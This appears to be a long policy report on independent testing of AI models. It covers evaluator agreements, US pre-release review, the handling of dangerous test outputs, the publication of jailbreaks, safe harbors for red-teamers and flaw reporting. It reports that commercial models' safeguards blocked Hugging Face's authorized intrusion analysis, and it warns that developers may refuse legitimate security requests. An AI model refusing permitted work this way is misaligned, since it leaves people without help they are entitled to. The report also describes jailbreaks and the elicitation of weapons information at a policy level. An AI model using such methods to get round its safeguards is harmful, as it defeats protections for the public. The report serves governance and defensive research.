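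Developers that sign the code must engage qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the code's conditions. They are also exempt if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

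Parts of the code could go almost directly into a test agreement. Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts, or the model's answers, without express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to pass the test. But if a test goes wrong, the developer may have no record of what its model did, so the agreement should require the evaluators to keep one.

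Under the code's definition of independence, evaluators must not depend financially on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions, including through contractual safeguards. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying. But the definition does not expressly give evaluators a right to publish their conclusions, so a developer could still try to insist on a veto over publication.

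### How voluntary the US framework is

The US framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test. The order calls for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing.

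The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), developers can submit closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, for review under agreed security terms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says only the participating companies may see the details. In October, Conner asked in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

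Conner thinks developers have little real choice. He had made this argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His main evidence is Anthropic's experience. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

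Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's politics, also describes the program as an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

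The shutdown followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Because an adversarial test helped cause the shutdown, developers have a reason to be wary of testers who might share their findings with the government. Anthropic's existing testing agreement with the Commerce Department did not prevent the shutdown. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic privately agreed to terms that included coordinating with the government on future models.

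Defenders of the administration can point out that OpenAI complied with a request, not an order. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Conner himself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers pre-release review reasonable in principle but objects to the secrecy. She notes that export rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, so companies could work out their obligations even though the government's assessment methods were classified.

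Conner's view is persuasive as a description of the pressure on developers. The order's statement about licensing offers them little protection, because under another section the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that agrees under this pressure probably still authorizes the government's testers, so their work would not be hacking. But a company that fears losing its main product for 19 days is poorly placed to demand a narrow scope or the right to publish results. The evidence consists of only one shutdown and one restricted release, both before officials finished the framework, so it doesn't show how they have used the final version.

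A separate White House accord will give developers more say over the auditors they hire. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, and agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator should check their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no regulatory requirements. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will presumably negotiate access and publication rights with its own auditor.

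## Storing, sharing and publishing dangerous or private outputs, from 2023

A successful test leaves a record of output the model should not have produced. The record may contain weapons-related instructions, working attack code, a stranger's phone number or a false accusation against a real person. The live model's safeguards do not protect a transcript on a tester's laptop, so someone who steals it gets the harmful output without having to jailbreak the model.

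### Weapons tests in secure facilities

In 2022 Anthropic released the attacks its crowdworkers wrote, but it was much more secretive when it tested for biological weapons risks. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get dangerous information from Anthropic's model. They used a specially built secure interface, without the monitoring that covers ordinary users.

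Anthropic published only general conclusions, including that the model sometimes gave accurate, expert-level detail and that changes to training reduced the harmful answers. The company called the details highly sensitive and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, so everyone else had to trust its account of how serious the problem was.

It is harder for a company to test alone whether an AI model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because the people who know which details are secret may not be allowed to tell the company. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).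 That October, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the NNSA to develop classified and unclassified tests for AI models.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how Anthropic and the NNSA used the test results without exchanging their most sensitive material. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that flags worrying conversations. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they checked the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations were harder to classify, and it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the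 Middle East.

The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the US government in May 2026 also allow classified testing, according to NIST.

### Export controls and nuclear secrecy

Testers outside these facilities can also produce legally restricted information. The most relevant US export rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data about military equipment, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both apply to information based on its content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

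The article reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four US developers by asking straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Working with an ITAR specialist, the testers concluded that every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, and the institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the rules.

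Sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A tester in Boston might need a license to show a colleague on a work visa a model's answer that contains controlled information. Published information is generally exempt, and this exemption covers much of what models write. But a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and a Just Security article points out that sending an answer to one user does not publish it. When the article appeared, neither of the agencies that enforce these rules had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

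The article recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. These plans include staff screening, access logs, security measures and regular audits. Under both sets of rules, sending or storing unclassified technical data generally does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end and meets other conditions, such as keeping it out of certain countries.

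The export controls that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 applied to the models, not to records of tests. But complying with such controls can mean collecting more personal data. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

Nuclear weapons information has its own, stricter law. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some of this information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from public sources. Communicating such information is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. In 1979 a federal court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author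 had pieced together from interviews and public information.

Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a developer would be liable if its model produced such information. They may be too confident, since the government dropped the *Progressive* case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the merits. It would be hard to accuse a tester of meaning harm if she secured the file and called the Department of Energy, but she would have a much weaker defense if she posted the answer online to prove her point.

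### A procedure for handling outputs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has suggested how to classify results from biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) puts general methods and main findings in a public tier. Detailed accounts of how an attack might unfold go only to trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model only to those who need to act on them, such as its developer.

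These tiers are for reports, but a testing firm can adapt them for raw transcripts. The firm testing the bank's customer-service agent might use the following procedure.

1. Classify each output as ordinary, personal or dangerous before anyone copies it. If in doubt, choose the stricter class until a specialist has looked.
2. Restrict access to named people who need the output for their work. Check nationality if export rules might apply.
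3. Encrypt the file and store the key separately. Do not paste the output into an email, a bug tracker or another company's AI model for grading, because each creates another copy.
4. Log who opens the file, when and why. Have someone else review the log.
5. Keep only what a fix needs. This is often the prompt, the model version, the settings and a neutral description of the answer.
6. Set a deletion date when saving the file, and make one person responsible for it.
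7. Delete every copy, including backups. If nobody can edit the backups, destroy the key. Record who deleted which file and when, without repeating its contents.

Illegal sexual images need different rules, because even storing them can be a crime. The firm cannot delete copies it does not control, such as any traffic AWS retains, so the deletion record should mention those copies.

### Three entries from the bank's log

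Suppose the firm's testers record three failures in one morning. In the first, the agent calls a tester a cheapskate. This is an ordinary output, so it can stay in the project file, where everyone on the team can read it. The firm can delete it with the other transcripts 90 days after the final report. Restricting access to it would be a mistake, because people who need special permission to read a mild insult will soon look for ways around the controls.

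Next, the agent gives out a real person's home address. The test database should contain only invented customers, so either someone copied real records into it or the model memorized the address in training. The tester stops and phones the bank, as the contract requires. One authorized employee compares the address with the bank's records to find out where it came from. The firm then replaces the address in the transcript with the words "real home address" and deletes the original within, say, two weeks, unless it has a legal reason to keep it.

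The firm should not keep a hash of the address as proof. A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text, so anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and find the match.

In the third entry, the agent answers a weapons-related question in technical detail. The tester cannot tell whether the answer is correct, so she treats it as dangerous and does not ask follow-up questions to see whether the model will improve on it. If the subject is nuclear or military, the firm calls a lawyer before showing the file to anyone else. Otherwise, a specialist judges the answer on a secure computer.

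The bank needs to know that its agent answered a forbidden kind of question, but it does not need the answer. Anthropic may need both the prompt and the answer, which the firm can send through a secure channel. Once Anthropic confirms it has them, the firm deletes its own copy of the answer. If the specialist finds the answer was wrong, the firm can relax the restrictions, but it should still report that the model failed to refuse.

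### Deleting personal data and keeping evidence

If the bank operates in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the address as soon as the firm records it. The regulation covers even false information about identifiable living people, so it also applies if a model wrongly accuses a named accountant of theft. The bank has the main responsibility because it decides why and how the test uses personal data. The firm must follow the bank's instructions and return or delete the data when the work ends. A researcher who tests on her own initiative has the main responsibility.

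Whoever is responsible for the data needs a legal basis for holding it. For a security test, this would usually be a legitimate interest in finding flaws. They must hold no more data than they need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive details such as someone's health or religion.

The bank may also have to report a data breach if the address came from its own records. It would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the customer. One address seen by one tester bound to secrecy is probably a low risk. But the live agent may have the same flaw, so the bank should check whether real users have seen other people's details.

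Deleting the transcript does not remove an address that the model has memorized. Only the developer can do something about that, for example by filtering the model's answers or retraining it. Repeating a false accusation to other people can be defamatory even if a model invented it. A report can leave out the name and say only that the model accused a real accountant of theft.

The best argument against deleting outputs quickly is that the evidence may be impossible to recreate. A rare failure may not recur while an auditor is watching, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. US courts can also punish people who destroy relevant evidence when they should expect a lawsuit. Under the GDPR, a person's right to have data erased does not apply where someone needs the data for a legal claim, or where erasing it would seriously impair research. These exceptions cover only the data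 necessary for those purposes.

A court can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing the copyright dispute between the New York Times and OpenAI ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The duty to save new conversations ended that September.

Legislators have added a narrower duty to keep records. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety reports, and lets them redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer that does so must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York has a similar rule that takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency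 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both rules cover only what developers cut from published documents, so they do not justify keeping every raw transcript for five years.

A testing firm can reduce the conflict by keeping a redacted transcript for auditors and storing the original separately. If a lawsuit seems likely, the firm's lawyers can suspend deletion of the original without letting more people read it. They should also set a date to review the suspension, because without one a temporary hold can easily become permanent.

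### Whether to publish attacks and outputs

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* summarizes several of his categories. The genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen is a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details, and an attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already known.

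Redaction works better against some of these hazards than others. A tester can remove a dangerous recipe from a report, but if the report identifies a model as unusually good at writing such recipes, attackers still learn which model to use. Bostrom's definition leaves out false information, although a wrong recipe could injure the person who tries it.

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in a developer's safety claims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report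 stated which version it used, so readers could understand the difference without seeing any dangerous biology.

Published attacks also help defenders test their own products and train filters. JailbreakBench, a widely used collection of attacks, requires contributors to share theirs openly so that others can repeat the tests.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* secret. They argue that publishing exact prompts makes misuse easier and lets developers train their models to resist those prompts without making the models safer in general. The second argument applies even if nobody misuses the prompts. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each decision by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

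Other papers also restrict access. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies hidden instructions that take effect only under certain conditions, and *ADVERSA* (2026) studies how well safeguards hold up over long conversations.

| Paper | Public | Withheld from the public | Who can get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Overall grade for each model; results by type of harm, averaged across models | Prompts, code, names of specific attacks, each model's results by type of harm | Authorized auditors and researchers |
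| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Overall success rates | Test data and attacks on specific products | Vetted researchers can request the detector and the program that generates test cases |
| *ADVERSA* | General strategies that worked | Exact prompts and two of the attack goals | Researchers who ask the author |

Readers can still learn something useful under these arrangements. For example, Maple and colleagues reveal no working attack but report that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight models. However, unauthorized readers have to trust the people with access.

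Such restraint is less common in research on AI hacking agents. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduced agents that can break into computer systems. Of these, 21 released their code and another six printed offensive prompts. Only four withheld code or limited access for security reasons, and the other 23 did not mention availability. More than half of the papers acknowledged that their work could be misused, but only 15% took a concrete step to prevent it. The review does not show that criminals used any of these agents.

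### What developers leave out, and who checks

Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards or model reports. Reed and colleagues examined the chemical and biological tests in three of these documents from spring 2025, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the documents included an example question. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for making them, so readers could not tell whether it measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

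Safety only partly explains these omissions. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three developers belonged, had recommended in March 2025 publishing one example question from each benchmark, with dangerous details removed. Commercial secrecy can also be a reason. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites both proprietary information and details that could help attackers as reasons for its redactions.

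An outside check can make it easier to trust a decision to withhold details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend that a developer give the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decide together what to withhold. They would sign a public record of what kinds of material were withheld and when they will reconsider. This procedure would probably be too slow for every transcript, but it suits the few results that could do serious damage.

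The hardest disagreement is over whether to publish elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. Readers cannot interpret a low score on a weapons test without knowing how hard the testers tried. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum found that many experts wanted developers to publish these techniques, but there was too little agreement to recommend it.

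Some of those experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This is reasonable, because the public needs evidence for the claim and the testing techniques did not produce anything dangerous. The same techniques might work on a more capable model, though, so a developer should try them on its next model before publishing them in full.

The forum suggests sharing specific weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works best for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer cannot fix downloaded copies, and an attack may still work on them long after the waiting period ends.

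## Testing without an invitation and the case for legal protection, from 2024

Many testers work uninvited and without a contract. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse or help plan a burglary, they have to ask it to, which the developer's usage policy usually forbids. Their prompts look much like those of someone misusing the system, so they risk having their accounts suspended or, in principle, being sued.

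In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer uninvited testers a safe harbor, a promise to protect those who keep to stated conditions. Many software companies already made similar promises to people who look for security holes. That month, over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

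### Seven developers' policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' policies and how they enforced them.

| Developer | Protection for research | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives users some reason | Lets users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
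| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows attacks that users report | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't be sure of protection before testing. Cohere took the simplest approach, allowing adversarial attacks as long as users immediately reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the result.

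Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how often this happened or whether the suspensions were fair. They did describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Its terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would find them and collect that money.

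The paper's examples of legal threats against researchers come mainly from older disputes in computer security and social media. Account suspension is the more immediate danger for most AI testers, because a researcher who loses her account may also lose the tool she needs for the rest of her work.

The authors and their colleagues thought that the bans also distorted research. Some researchers waited for others to go first and then copied methods that had gone unpunished. Some chose milder subjects, such as text rather than shocking images. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

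These impressions came from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they cannot show how many others the bans deterred. A skeptic could cite the many published jailbreaks as evidence against a deterrent effect. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of this research comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less connected researchers may not want to take the risk. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no figures.

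### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The developer would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim that they had illegally circumvented copyright protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The developer would not have the final say on what counts as good faith. The promise would cover civil claims but not criminal charges.

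Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It could not restrict research because the work went against its interests. It would have to offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. Security researchers already work under similar rules.

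The paper also sketches how a developer could decide whom to protect. A researcher would register before starting, giving her affiliation, her account key, the sensitive topics she planned to test and her timetable. If the developer's filters later flagged her account, staff would look up the registration and check that she belonged to a recognized research institution, that her prompts matched her plan, and that she had not broken the disclosure rules. If the developer suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a set period, such as 30 days.

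Alternatively, universities and non-profits could approve researchers and give them accounts that the developer could trace to the institution. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

### Impostors, good faith and existing access programs

Longpre and colleagues say that criminals would gain nothing by posing as researchers, because the legal promise would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. Klyman and colleagues go further and say that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

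That goes too far, because an impostor whose account stays open longer gets more attempts, and not every criminal has a foreign government's skills. The danger also depends on the subject. A developer risks little by letting a stranger keep testing for sexism, but it has good reason to be cautious if she keeps asking how to culture a pathogen. The 2024 paper is more careful than the later memo and calls for more empirical study of the trade-offs.

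A developer may also be unable to tell in advance who is acting in good faith. Registration helps, because a plan filed before the test is better evidence of good faith than an explanation given after a suspension. But requiring affiliation with a recognized institution would exclude many of the people the proposal is meant to help, possibly including independent artists like Southen. Registration also reveals what a researcher plans to test, so the developer could fix that one weakness before she starts.

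Company access programs can give researchers free use of a model and deeper access than the public gets. But the company chooses who gets in, and applicants without connections may never hear back. OpenAI also runs a network of vetted testers, but it decides whom to use for each project, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Such programs are useful, but they are a poor substitute for testing by people the company did not choose.

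Klyman and colleagues report that some companies liked the idea of a safe harbor, but many legal teams were wary of promising more than the law required. Several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them do so.

### What companies have changed since

OpenAI was the first company to respond. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found it unclear which activities qualified.

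Other companies have since added AI to the programs through which they accept reports of security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most since 2023. They counted Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among nine companies that actively encouraged reports of AI flaws. Anthropic, for example, expanded its rewards program to cover universal jailbreaks, which work against a model's safeguards across many subjects.

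Thirty-six percent of the companies had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. However, the policies often exclude the flaws that uninvited testers are most likely to find. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

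Companies gave reasons for this. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". These are fair reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they do not justify suspending the person who reports one. OpenAI and some other companies accept reports of unsafe model behavior through a separate, unpaid channel.

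Companies have made it easier to report flaws but have done less to permit the tests that find them. The bans at Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force in late November 2026, so an uninvited tester has to read both the disclosure policy and the usage policy and work out which one applies.

### Why one flaw may need several reports

A tester who finds a flaw must also decide whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one company made the faulty product and can fix it. AI flaws often involve more than one company, partly because the same attack can work on several developers' models. Products that run on the same model may also share its flaws.

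In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another team argued for better reporting of flaws by outsiders. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *FLARE-AI*, for which they surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behavior that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition covers biased or abusive answers as well as security holes.

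They found that researchers often did not know where to send a report. Developers rarely seemed to share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw, so the tester had to notify each company herself. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and asked for different information. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and an uninvited tester who signs a report of a jailbreak also admits that she broke the usage policy.

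A useful report should let its recipient reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. Drawing on the *FLARE-AI* form, it should cover:

- the model and version, how the tester reached it (for example, through the developer's website or another company's product), and her location, since laws differ;
- what the system did, what it should have done and which policy it violated;
- the steps to reproduce the flaw, with evidence of how often they work;
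- who could be harmed, how badly, and whether anyone has been harmed already;
- whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately;
- whether the tester has told the public, or when she plans to.

Companies that receive reports want all of this, but testers may give up on a long form. The *FLARE-AI* form therefore requires only six fields and shows further questions where relevant. It asks early whether a report involves illegal sexual images of children and, if so, directs the tester to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

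The model's developer should usually receive the report first, since it can retrain the model or add a filter. If the tester found the flaw in another company's product that uses the model, that deployer needs to know too, because it may be able to limit the damage by removing the model's access to customer accounts. Piao and colleagues recommend that deployers either forward reports to the developer or say publicly which models they use.

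When a flaw affects several developers, a neutral coordinator can help, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done for software. If the flaw has already hurt someone, the tester can also report it to a public database of AI incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

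The *FLARE-AI* system can send one report to all the recipients the tester selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests a similar arrangement in which organizations subscribe to labels. Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

Wider sharing makes a leak more likely, and one company might publish before another has fixed the flaw. The tester should therefore get all recipients to agree on a publication date, and send working attacks only to those who need them. Longpre and colleagues reduce the risk of a leak by not storing reports centrally, where attackers could steal them. They tried early versions of their reporting system with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

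Better forms also leave a legal problem unsolved. A tester who wants to find out whether a jailbreak works on five developers' models has to try it on all five, and may break five usage policies. A safe harbor from one developer does not protect her from the other four.

### HackerOne's terms for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that any of its client companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, the terms are meant to give AI researchers protection similar to what the Justice Department's 2022 policy gives security researchers. The terms cover tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to bypass its safeguards or provoke unintended outputs, even when no conventional security flaw is involved.

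| Subject | What the adopting company promises | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | To treat good-faith AI research as authorized | AI systems that the company does not own or control |
| Legal action | Not to take legal action over such research | Action by prosecutors or other companies |
| Terms of service | Limited exemptions from restrictive terms | Other companies' terms |
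| Outside claims | To support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim | Support need not mean paying her costs |

Adopting the terms does not change the list of systems a company has opened to testing. A company could display HackerOne's badge and still keep its newest chatbot out of scope, so a researcher also has to check the list.

HackerOne also recommends how safe harbors should work, though it words this advice for security research. It says protection should apply from the start, without requiring researchers to accept terms when they submit a report. The company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which addresses the objection that Longpre and colleagues had raised to Anthropic's and Meta's policies. It also should not withdraw protection later because of a disagreement.

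The terms cover only systems a company owns or controls, which leaves a large gap for products built on someone else's model. If the bank adopted the terms and an uninvited researcher jailbroke its customer-service agent, she would still need a similar promise from Anthropic. HackerOne names Anthropic as a client, but clients do not have to adopt these terms.

The framework is closer to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed than to their technical one. The commitments HackerOne announced do not include keeping researchers' accounts open. A company could keep its promise not to sue and still end a project by suspending the researcher's account.

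HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in can turn it off only by going through HackerOne, which gives researchers some assurance that the company will not drop the terms on impulse after an embarrassing report.

### State laws that leave researchers out

Legislators could protect researchers from companies that make no such promises, but recent state bills do not. disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). As of August 24, four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. Several mentioned good faith, but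 only in reference to developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing.

These bills impose duties on large developers and create no offenses for researchers. They mostly affect people who use a model to test something else, such as a security consultant who asks Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a client's network. disclose.io is concerned that developers will respond to the bills by refusing more requests that look like hacking, whether or not the user has permission.

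It argues that laws requiring developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks lead them to list hacking in their safety plans as a risk to reduce. Developers reduce it with filters and refusals, which often cannot distinguish a consultant from a criminal. Most of these laws give developers no reason to check whether the consultant has authorization.

disclose.io admits that the last link is an inference. The bills concern disasters with at least dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, far beyond any ordinary security test. Developers were also refusing such requests before the bills existed. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis. It used a downloadable model instead. New laws may make developers slower to relax these filters, but they did not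 create the problem.

The bills differ in whether their wording could cover an authorized test. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention authorization. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a consultant who directs each step, but perhaps not one who lets an agent test a client's network overnight. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack.

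disclose.io recommends that other states copy Connecticut's definition. It also wants each law to say that developers need not restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is authorized to test. That sentence would not force a developer to help anyone, but it would give the developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asked why the model answers such requests. It would do nothing for someone who jailbreaks the model itself without permission.

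Draft guidance from NIST recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not finalized it by August 2026.

Congress has not provided this legal protection either. In 2024, Klyman and colleagues suggested that Congress extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to AI platforms. They also suggested that the Defense Department's rewards for finding security flaws in AI models cover unsafe behavior. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, contained no provision on security research. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered. By December 4, a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026).

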